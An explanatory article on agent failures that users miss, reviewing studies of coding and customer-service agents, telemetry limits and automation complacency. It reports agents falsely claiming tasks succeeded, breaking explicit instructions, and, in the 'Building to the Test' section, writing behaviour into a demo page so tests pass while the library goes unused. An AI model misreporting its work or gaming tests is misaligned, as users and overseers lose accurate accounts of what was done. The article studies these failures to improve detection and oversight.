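# AI agent failures that users do not notice

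## What an unnoticed agent failure is

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a code editor, a database or a web browser. Sometimes an agent delivers wrong work, and the user accepts it because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The company that runs the agent may not know either, because much of what it knows about failures comes from users who complain, retry or leave when they notice a problem. A user who notices nothing has no reason to do any of these. A count of complaints therefore covers only failures that users noticed, and the actual number may be quite different.

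### How an agent works

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent". *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines it practically as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents.

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it can use tools. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, describes a move from asking for information to delegating work. The agent opens files, runs commands and changes documents on the user's behalf. Somebody has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer before it has any effect on the work, but an agent may have already acted on the mistake.

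An agent runs a language model in a loop. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in coding agents. The model reasons about the task and picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. The loop ends when the model writes a final response instead of calling another tool, so the model normally decides when the job is finished.

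Liu and colleagues define a step as one model call or tool call. A turn is a user's prompt plus everything the agent does in response, and a session is a series of turns. In their data on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot from the first week of June 2026, the median session had three turns and 15 model calls and lasted 4.2 minutes, but the longest 10% lasted about three hours or more. Users directly triggered 13% of the model calls. The agent's previous step triggered the other 87%, and a user who reads only the final response sees none of those.

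The trajectory of an agent run is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. For a customer-service agent, it might include the customer's message, an order lookup and the data it returned, a call to the payment system and the system's reply, and the agent's closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent ends its run with "Your flight has been booked", that message is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

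The trajectory of a failed task can contain evidence of the failure, such as an error message that the agent did not act on. But if the agent misunderstood the request and every tool worked as designed, the trajectory can look like a success throughout.

### What developers record

Developers cannot read every trajectory because there are too many and they contain users' private material. Johnston and colleagues, for instance, had automated classifiers sort Codex requests so that no researcher read the underlying messages. Developers do have plenty of usage telemetry, the data that a product automatically records about what its users do.

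One such signal is acceptance, which the product logs when the user keeps or discards a suggested change. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of the code editor Cursor have mined more than 400 million of these decisions a day. The product can also log edits, when the user rewrites part of the result, and retries, when the user asks for the same thing again. Users also give signals when they interrupt the agent, complain, leave a rating, or abandon the session.

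Most of these signals can mean more than one thing. When Anthropic sorted the reasons people interrupted its coding agent, Claude Code, the most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, people found the agent slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had enough help to continue alone.

Telemetry often also includes technical data on the run. The dataset Liu and colleagues used had times, durations, amounts of text, the names of models and tools, and a success or failure status. To protect confidentiality, they did not collect prompts, file contents, model outputs, source code or the details the agent passed to each tool. The status in such a log describes the tool call, not the task, so if an agent replaces a correct phone number with a wrong one and the database accepts the change, the log records a success.

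Some developers go further and estimate from the transcripts whether the user got what they wanted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The model looked for signs of success such as passing tests, explicit approval from the user, and commits (changes saved to a project's history). It also looked for errors, failed tests, retries and user pushback as signs of failure. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not observe users' real-world outcomes and cannot measure whether anybody later used or discarded the code.

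### Failure and ground truth

An agent run fails when the delivered work does not do what the user needed, even if nobody objects. The non-profit Partnership on AI's report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses much the same standard, failure to meet user goals. A user's need can include things the request leaves out. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the customer list" also needs it to keep the customers on the list.

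Wang and colleagues put the distinction into symbols. Let z be the specification that the user has in mind, which the written instruction may convey only in part, and let o be the agent's output. The user forms a judgement s(o, z), which may be mistaken. There is also a correct verdict, y\*(o, z). They define verifiability as the expected agreement between the two:

V = E[A(s, y\*)]

where A is a measure of agreement such as accuracy. An unnoticed failure is the case in which s is "fine" and y\* is "wrong".

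V can be high even when the user misses most failures. Suppose an agent delivers 100 pieces of work, ten of them faulty, and the user accepts all 100. The user's judgement matches the correct verdict 90 times out of 100, even though the user missed all ten failures.

"Ground truth" usually means the correct verdict, which people can't simply look up. They establish it as well as they can by reading the database, running the code on real inputs or asking an expert. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* uses the term more narrowly when it quotes Anthropic's advice that an agent should gain "ground truth" from its environment at each step. There it means tool results and the output of code. A passing test is ground truth in this narrower sense, even though the test may not have checked what the user needed.

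Graders can also be wrong in the other direction. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from τ2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test as written counted this as a failure, although in Anthropic's view the customer got a better solution. (The airline might see it differently.)

### Visible to whom, and when

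"Invisible" needs an observer and a time before it means anything. For agent failures there are three observers to keep apart.

The user sees the final response and perhaps some of the changed files, and usually judges them within minutes. The user knows best what the task was for, but may lack the skill or time to check the result.

An automated monitor is software that follows the run. Partnership on AI uses the term "real-time failure detection" for systems that track an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call in a person. A monitor can follow every step without getting tired, but it works only with the data it receives. That data may include error codes but nothing about what the user meant.

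An accountant reconciling payments, an engineer hunting for a bug, or an auditor reviewing a random sample might check the outcome of an agent's work. They can compare it with the system of record, the database or ledger that holds the authoritative state of what the agent was supposed to change. But these checks happen late and cover only a fraction of the cases.

A monitor can detect a failure that the user does not notice until weeks or months later.

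The term "invisible failure" comes from research on chatbots. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call a failure invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no overt indication of a problem. They classified 79% of the failures in their sample of conversations as invisible. A failure is visible if the user reacted to it, for example with a correction, a complaint or a restated request. They label a conversation "mixed" if it contains both kinds of failure, for example when a user corrects a factual error but doesn't notice that the system silently dropped a requirement.

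This definition depends on what the user does, not on what the user knows. Some users see the fault and fix it by hand without saying so, and in the conversation they look the same as users who never saw it. Potts and Sudhof also count what they call the walkaway, in which the user stops writing with the problem unsolved. So a failure can be invisible even if the user noticed it, because it is hidden first of all from whoever studies the user's behaviour, which in practice is the developer.

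### Three kinds of case

A developer at an online shop asks an agent for code that applies discount vouchers. The tests pass, and the developer accepts the code. No test covers an order with two vouchers, for which the code subtracts the larger discount twice. This is a silent defect, meaning a fault in delivered work that passes the checks available when the user accepts it. The fault can be found in the code from the first day, but it has no effect until a customer enters a second voucher.

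A customer asks a support agent for a refund. The agent replies that the refund is on its way, and the customer says thank you and gives five stars, but the shop never sends the money. This is a false success, an agent's claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not. The payments ledger would show within the hour that no refund was paid, but a person or a program has to check it. The sample test for a refund task in Anthropic's guide checks that the refund has the status "processed", along with the tone of the reply.

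**A corrupted record that surfaces months later.** A clinic's receptionist asks an agent to merge duplicate patient entries, and the agent also merges the entries of two different people with the same name. The list looks tidier. Four months later, one of the two patients calls to ask why she received a reminder for an appointment she never made. The time between the faulty merge and her call is the detection delay, during which staff have been adding notes to the combined record. Because the agent damaged the clinic's system of record, staff need an older copy, or the patients themselves, to work out which information belongs to which patient.

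The kinds overlap. The voucher code also writes wrong totals into the shop's accounts, where they sit as corrupted records.

A crash is different because it is hard to miss. The program stops, the user gets an error message and cannot go on, and the log records the error. A crash can waste a lot of time, but users don't mistake it for finished work. Telemetry is well suited to counting such events. Liu and colleagues, for example, used it to show that tool calls failed in 9% of Copilot turns and that the agents then went into loops of retries.

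| Case | The user, on the day | An automated monitor, on the day | Someone who checks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | Gets an error message | Logs an error | Has little left to discover |
| Code with a hidden fault | Sees passing tests | Logs passing tests | Finds the fault by close review, or when an unusual order triggers it |
| Refund never issued | Reads a confirmation | Can catch it by comparing the message with the payment calls | Finds no payment in the ledger |
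| Corrupted record | Sees a tidy list | Logs a successful change | Needs an older copy or a complaint from a patient |

### Longer tasks and less supervision

Whether a failure goes unnoticed depends partly on how closely somebody watches, and people are giving agents longer jobs. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point in the week. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports OpenAI's own figure of 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day a human researcher worked, as of mid-August 2026. At that rate, a researcher who spent the whole day watching one agent at a time would see less than a third of the work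 live.

OpenAI's researchers are not typical, and most agent use is still brief and involves a person. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, the median Claude Code turn took around 45 seconds, and 73% of tool calls on its public API appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. According to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), economists at the corporate-card company Ramp found that business use of AI falls at weekends just as ordinary card spending does, which suggests to them that employees start and supervise most of it.

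How users supervise an agent changes with experience, though. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that newer users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. But interrupting depends on seeing something odd while the agent is still working, and the clinic's receptionist, who saw a tidy list on the screen, had no reason to interrupt.

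## Why usage data misses what users do not notice

When the clinic's agent merged two patients' records, the receptionist saw a tidy list and moved on, so the developer received the same data as from a successful run. Developers can detect a failure from usage data only if the user notices the failure and reacts to it, the product records the reaction, and somebody reads the record correctly.

### From failure to signal

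Some kinds of failure drop out far more often than others. For a class of failures i, let f_i be the number of failures, n_i the chance that the user notices one, and r_i the chance that a user who has noticed it reacts. If the product records every reaction and the developer reads them all correctly, the expected number of signals is

S_i = f_i × n_i × r_i

As an invented example, suppose an agent crashes 60 times in a week and makes 60 silent errors. Users notice 95% of the crashes but only 10% of the silent errors, and they complain about 80% of the failures they notice. The developer then gets about 46 complaints about crashes (60 × 0.95 × 0.8) and 5 about silent errors (60 × 0.10 × 0.8), so crashes account for about 90% of the complaints but only half of the failures. Fixing every crash would cut complaints by about 90% and leave all 60 silent errors in place.

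More data does not help. With ten times as many users, the developer would get 456 complaints about crashes and 48 about silent errors, which is the same proportion as before.

A developer who knew n and r could calculate the number of failures by dividing: 4.8 / (0.10 × 0.8) = 60. But telemetry does not contain n. With r at 0.8, the same five complaints could come from 12 failures of which users notice half, or from 120 failures of which they notice one in twenty. For the same reason, a drop in complaints is hard to interpret. The agent may be making fewer mistakes, or a new version might write more convincing summaries, so that users notice fewer of its mistakes.

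Users can fail to notice even when an agent has stopped working. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. Fourteen of them ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. When this happened, Operator generally froze without an error message, and many participants did not notice that anything had gone wrong. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing." Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Users who blame something other than the agent are unlikely to complain about it.

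So n depends on the interface as well as the fault, since the same stall would be hard to miss if it came with a clear error message. The participants were all new to agents, and experienced users may do better. On the other hand, a researcher was asking the participants what they thought was happening, and users at home don't get that prompt.

Usage data can also miss a user's reaction to a failure, for instance when a programmer corrects the agent's code by hand without mentioning it in the chat. This probably happens often. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 6,000 coding sessions in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into the final commits. Programmers discard code for many reasons, so the other 56% was not necessarily faulty, but they seem to do much of their judging outside the chat.

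### How many failures draw no reaction

To estimate n and r, someone other than the user has to decide which runs failed. In experiments, researchers can give programmers code with known defects and count how many they miss. Potts and Sudhof looked for failures in ordinary chatbot use by having a language model reread old conversations.

One study used a random sample of 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats without their names. The model Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it. The model found failures in 62,557, or 63%.

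| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failed conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible: the user reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible: the user gave no sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some failures and not to others | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that looks for complaints and corrections would catch just 12% of failures. But users also reacted to something in the mixed conversations, so such a system could flag up to 21% of failed conversations, though it would find only part of what went wrong in the mixed ones. These shares are rough estimates of n × r in the formula, across all kinds of failure. They do not give n and r separately, because a transcript does not show whether a silent user noticed the mistake.

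The researchers sorted the invisible failures into eight patterns, which they call archetypes. One conversation can show several.

| Archetype | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| The walkaway | The user stops writing although the problem is unsolved |
| The silent mismatch | The system gives a plausible answer to a different question, and nobody points this out |
| The confidence trap | The system states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
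| The drift | The conversation moves away from what the user wanted |
| The death spiral | The user keeps correcting the system and gets much the same answer back |
| The contradiction unravel | The system reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
| The partial recovery | Somebody spots the error, but the repair is incomplete |
| The mystery failure | The user did not get what they wanted, and no other pattern explains why |

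The walkaway was the most common, followed by the silent mismatch and the confidence trap. Each of these three appeared in more conversations than visible failures did. The mystery failure appeared in only ten conversations.

The walkaway is also the hardest to interpret. A person who leaves after an incomplete answer may have given up in annoyance or may have got enough from it. The confidence trap and the silent mismatch are better evidence of failures that users did not notice, because in both, the user accepts a wrong answer. The death spiral hardly fits the word "invisible", since by definition the user repeats a request or corrects the system.

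Visibility also varied with the subject. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof point out that users there are often experts who can spot a mistake and are inclined to say so. The silent mismatch was associated with creative writing. A company that compared complaints across uses might therefore conclude that its product is worst at programming, when programmers are just better at noticing its mistakes.

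### How far to trust the 79%

The judges were language models, and they agreed less when they read the conversations themselves. Potts and Sudhof measured agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When both models worked from the transcripts, kappa was 0.62, and they disagreed about whether a failure was invisible in a quarter of cases.

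The researchers then changed the method so that models first tagged each conversation with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration", and the two judges saw only a short report of the tags. Kappa rose to 0.84, and the 79% comes from this version. But two judges who read the same summary will tend to agree whether or not it is right. On the "factual error" tag itself, kappa was only 0.49. High agreement also cannot rule out a mistake that both models share.

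A bigger problem is that 63% of the conversations had only one turn. Someone who leaves after one message has no chance to complain about the reply, so a failure there is invisible almost by definition. Potts and Sudhof's own figures suggest that single-turn conversations supplied roughly three quarters of the invisible failures, since 79% of all failures were invisible but only 50% of those in longer conversations were. Potts and Sudhof nevertheless say that single-turn conversations do not account for most of the invisible failures. The 50% figure is still high, and it is the better guide to how often people stay silent when they have the chance to complain.

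ChatGPT has also improved since 2024. To test whether the findings hold for newer models, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-turn prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the new ones. The vast majority of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, and the same three archetypes dominated.

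The failure rate, f in the formula, fell by a factor of four or more. This is good news, although Opus 4.6 was grading its own answers among the others. The finding on visibility means much less, because no user read the new answers and so none could object to them. We therefore can't tell from the rerun whether n changed.

These figures also do not carry over directly to agents. An agent does much of its work out of the user's sight, which should make failures harder to notice. But people go on to use what it produces, and a program that will not start is easier to spot than a wrong date in a chatbot's answer.

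### Satisfied users with failed tasks

Customer-service agents can be tested more reliably because a program can check the database after the conversation ends. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems. The raters did not know whether the agent had completed the task. They rated 40 conversations as satisfying (at least 5 out of 7), but the agent had not completed the task in 23 of them (57.5%).

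Failure was as common among the conversations that the raters liked as in the whole sample of 150, where 57.3% of the tasks had failed, so the raters' approval carried no information about success. The estimate for the liked conversations is rough because there were only 40 of them, and the true share of failures could plausibly be anywhere between about 42% and 71%.

The raters were outsiders reading transcripts in which a language model played the customers. Real customers have a stake in the result and might read more carefully. But when a shop asks for a rating at the end of a chat, the customer usually knows little more than what the agent has just told them. The pattern also appears outside customer service. In a separate set of mathematics tutoring sessions, people rated 31 sessions at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those were wrong.

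Technical logs would not have helped much either. Bodhwani and colleagues counted 1,485 failures across all 25 agent configurations, and in 96.5% of them the conversation ended normally. An alarm triggered only by interrupted conversations would have caught the other 3.5%.

A language model judged conversations more accurately when it was given more information. When it had the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, 20.0% of the conversations it approved had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that larger set. When it had only the dialogue and rated how satisfied a shopper would feel, 32.7% of the conversations it approved had failed, and its ratings were no better than chance at telling successes from failures. The two judges also had different instructions, so the extra information may not explain the whole gap.

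*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what happens when users see the result. Agents built on nine models carried out 74 web tasks for simulated users, including older people, students and busy managers. Some tasks required actions on copies of real websites, such as sending an email or booking a stay. The simulated users judged the work on these tasks twice, first on delivery and again after seeing what had changed on the site.

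In 800 runs, the agent failed such a task according to an automatic check. When the agent delivered its work, the simulated users believed the task was done in 56% of these runs. After they saw the state of the site, that fell to 27%, so looking at the result eliminated roughly half of the possibly mistaken approvals.

Some users who were satisfied with a run that the checker failed were not mistaken. A cautious user might ask the agent to draft an offer to a freelancer and stop before sending it. If the agent does so, the user is satisfied, but the checker records a failure because it was written for a task that includes sending the offer. Li and colleagues examined 343 action runs that had scored worse than the same task in its original wording, and in 138 of them the agent had stopped because the user wanted it to. A developer who treated every mismatch between checker and user as an unnoticed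 failure would wrongly count runs like these.

In the other 205 runs, users thought the task was done 55% of the time when the agent's final reply misrepresented the outcome, and 41% of the time otherwise. This difference is consistent with users believing what the agent reports. But a language model played the users, and Li and colleagues warn that simulated ratings cannot replace feedback from real people.

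### When satisfaction does track success

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent with a helper that keeps track of the user's preferences. Simulated users rated the agent's work from 1 to 5. For the version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, satisfaction correlated with whether the code passed the task's tests (r = 0.74), which explained 55% of the variation in satisfaction. If real users rated work as the simulated users did, a drop in satisfaction would be a decent warning that an agent had started to fail.

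But these simulated users knew things that a real user often doesn't. Each received the full trajectory of the run and the complete description of the problem, including what the agent had not been told at the start. In one sample rating in the paper, the simulated user wrote that the issue remains unresolved "per the evaluation", which suggests that it knew the test results. A rater with that much information has an n close to 1.

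Satisfaction seems to track success when the person can see the outcome, which would explain much of why the studies disagree. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, people who saw only a conversation could not tell success from failure. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a rater who saw nearly everything usually could. Li and colleagues' simulated users saw the agent's reply first and changed their minds when they saw the website. Coding and customer service also differ in other ways, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

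In 21.5% of cases for the same version of the agent, the task failed but even the well-informed raters were highly satisfied. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases by hand and found that the raters knew the task had failed but gave the agent credit for a sensible investigation or clear communication. A user who is satisfied after a failed task may therefore have noticed the failure, and a satisfaction score cannot be used to determine whether they did.

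### What developers' objections can show

In the largest of these studies of real agent use, Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions, from 1,639 software projects, in which programmers worked with coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. They looked for breakdowns between developer and agent, which they call misalignment, and counted only those where the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation. By design, the study excluded cases where the developer noticed nothing or quietly rewrote the code.

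Within that limit the work is careful. A language model first extracted 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass threw out 46% of them because the conversation did not support the claim. In some of these, the model had objected to the agent's behaviour but the developer had not. A company that relied on the first pass alone would have misread almost half of its signals. Two experts checked 200 of the 16,118 remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. Two annotators checked 30 sessions for episodes that the method had missed and gave it an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness, but that score covers only episodes in which the developer had objected.

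The study is good evidence of what developers object to. In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by saying an upload had succeeded when the next message showed it had failed. Some episodes fall into more than one category. These results show that agents make false claims about their work in everyday use, and that developers catch some of them.

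The 23% is a share of the episodes that somebody noticed. False claims that developers believed are not in the data, so the figure does not measure how often developers fail to catch them. Tang and colleagues expect to have captured broken instructions more completely than small coding errors, because people complain about broken instructions but often fix small errors without complaining. Faulty code made up 18% of the episodes, but its share of all failures may be considerably higher.

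The figures on harm have the same limit. A language model, using only the conversation, classified 90.5% of the episodes as losing the developer only effort or trust, with no damage to the project or other systems. Its severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of the cases they checked. The log would not show damage that surfaced after the session ended, and in 90.7% of the episodes the conversation does not show whether anybody resolved the problem. If harmful failures are also harder to notice, the sample would make failures look less harmful than they are.

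Comparisons between groups are risky for the same reason. Developers who used an agent inside a code editor objected 0.132 times per message they sent, and those who used one from the command line objected 0.051 times. The command-line agents may have made fewer mistakes, but their users may also have noticed fewer, because people tend to hand over larger jobs on the command line and follow them less closely. The two groups also used different agents for different work.

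The rate of developer objections fell between February 2025 and April 2026. This is encouraging, and better models are a likely reason, but the share of episodes in which the agent misreported its own work rose over the same period. Objections would fall if agents made fewer mistakes, or if developers came to trust their agents and read less of what they produced. The log would look the same in both cases. Finding out which happened would require checking the code from sessions in which the developer never objected.

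## Faulty code that passes its checks and is accepted

Code is a good place to study failures that users do not notice, because researchers can examine it again after a developer has accepted it.

### From request to acceptance

Suppose a developer at a gym asks an agent for a function that works out what each member owes. The request says to add up approved charges and leave out cancelled ones. The developer also expects refunds to come off the total, but does not write this down. The agent writes code that fits the most likely reading of the request:

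```python
total = 0
for charge in charges:
    if charge.status == "approved":
        total += charge.amount
```

The code adds every approved charge and skips everything else. This is right for a cancelled charge but wrong for a refund, which the code should subtract. The agent tests the function on an ordinary bill and on a bill with a cancellation, and reports that all tests pass. The developer sees tidy code and passing tests and accepts the change, and the gym's bills leave out refunds from then on.

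The example simplifies a task from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on how well programmers check an agent's work. A test that pairs a charge with an equal refund exposes the fault:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved charges of $40 and $25 | $65 | $65 | Pass |
| Approved charge of $40, cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 | Pass |
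| Approved charge of $40, refund of $40 | $0 | $40 | Fail |

More tests with ordinary or cancelled charges would not reveal the fault. Line coverage, a common measure of how much of the code the tests run, would not reveal it either. One approved charge runs all four lines, so coverage is already 100%, and a coverage tool cannot count a missing line.

### When passing tests mean little

A test for refunds can itself be wrong. An agent that has misread refunds as a kind of cancellation may write a test that expects $40 in the last row of the table. The faulty code then passes, and the developer sees a passing test with "refund" in its name.

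*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend programs in stages, suggests that agents' own tests can be very weak evidence that their code works. The agents ended 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Across all stages, 50.4% passed the hidden tests, so a pass on the agents' own tests was almost no help in predicting a pass on the hidden ones. Some of the agents' tests targeted the right behaviour but expected the wrong result. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents never noticed the error they had left behind.

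Better tests from someone else help, but an agent can pass them without delivering what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library (code that other programs can reuse). A library shows nothing on screen by itself, so the 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that should have used the library.

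In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and wrote real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve, the agents could run the tests as they worked, and eleven ended with 221 or 222 passes. But in seven of those eleven, the agent had written at least part of the table's behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version of that behaviour was missing or unused.

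Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. All 29 column-resizing tests still passed after this change to a library that the page bypassed, but 12 of the 29 failed after the same change to a library that the page used. A developer who looked only at the score would have accepted a library that nobody could reuse. The study covered only 18 runs on a single task, so we cannot estimate from it how often this happens.

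One remedy is to check that the tests catch the faults they are meant to catch. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the person running a coding agent deliberately recreated failures and confirmed that the matching tests failed. In the gym example, this would mean removing the refund rule from a correct version and seeing whether any test fails. An audit in the same project stopped running without producing a failure. The pass rate in another report included only checks that gave a result, so a check that never ran was left out of the total.

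### How closely developers look

Once a faulty change passes the tests, the developer is often the last person who could stop it. For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 professional developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to before. When the agent's response changed code, the developers reviewed the changed lines in 67% of cases. They rejected changes only 10% of the time.

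Participants usually asked the agent to improve its work instead of rejecting it, so the low rejection rate does not mean that they approved everything else. Of their requests for code changes, 52% were for refinements of earlier ones. Most participants were new to the tool, and they knew that a researcher was watching, so they may have been more careful than usual. But the agent ran on a 2024 model, so they had more to correct than they would with current models.

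Kumar and colleagues could not count missed faults, because nobody knew in advance which changes were faulty. Researchers can count them in an experiment where they plant the faults themselves.

### An experiment with planted faults

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the function for each task. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it contained a silent defect, which the task's checks did not catch. In the other two it contained a visible defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment pointing to it. The researchers varied the order between participants.

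Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, but the researchers told them at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could reread the full list of requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. So they had more information than the developer in the gym example, who never wrote the refund rule down.

The developers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they submitted faulty code, they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a developer's confidence is weak evidence that the code is correct.

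Most participants did check the code. The researchers traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly. They most often missed defects because their checks were too general. In 23 attempts, they reran the supplied example, asked the agent to "check" the code without naming a risk, or did something similar. On the billing task, rerunning an example without a refund only produces another pass. In five attempts, participants had the evidence on their screen but did not recognise what it meant.

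The 39% figure depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed the timetable defect, in which the code merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Average confidence was above 4 on both tasks.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

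Participants also improved after seeing how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. Their success rate on silent defects rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks addressed the requirements. The feedback probably helped, since one participant described looking for a "trap" after failing a task that had seemed to go well. Practice may have helped too.

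A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came directly after a visible one, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The difference is large, but those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Across the whole study, participants caught about two in five silent defects, whether or not they had already encountered a visible one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the short-lived effect suggestive, which seems right.

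Developers may miss more or fewer faults in everyday work than in the experiment. Real changes are often much longer than one function, which makes faults harder to find. But developers know their own projects and have to deal with the consequences of any faults they miss, whereas one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort. Faults that agents produce naturally may also be easier or harder to spot than faults that researchers design.

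### Traces of scrutiny in behaviour

Participants' behaviour was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had caught the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, and they went without typing for a larger share of that time (62% against 43%). Typing speed, cursor movement, eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of task.

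The pauses are consistent with people reading and thinking. But anyone who found a defect also had to fix it, and the researchers timed the whole task. Part of the five-minute difference is therefore probably repair work, and some of the pauses may be waits for the agent to make a correction.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative. The sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough, on a 5-point scale, on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, because people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low.

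Code editors can record time and pauses, so usage telemetry could give some evidence of how carefully a user looked at the code, but it would not show whether the code was faulty. After the researchers adjusted for task length, participants typed and moved the cursor about as much on silently faulty code as on correct code.

A company could use such data to choose which changes to inspect first. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, and users catch 20% of the faults when they accept quickly and 60% when they take their time. Then 8 of every 100 quick acceptances would leave a fault in the program, compared with 4 of every 100 slow ones. Even so, 92 of every 100 quick acceptances would be fine.

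### Automation complacency

People also checked less in older kinds of automated work. In automation complacency, the person responsible for monitoring an automated system checks it too rarely, so performance suffers. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire to measure it, notes that researchers have observed it in both experts and novices and that it is more likely with highly reliable systems.

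*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. But operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

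She also cited experiments which found that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. This limit applies less directly to code, since a reviewer can read a finished change at any pace. The effect of a long run of good results is more relevant. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking an AI system at first, then handing the work over once it was doing well.

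Bainbridge recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. The fault in the gym agent's code is also hard for the person in charge to notice. The agent does not compensate for it, but an ordinary bill looks the same with or without it.

According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Users who run several agents at once, or do other work while an agent runs, are in a similar position.

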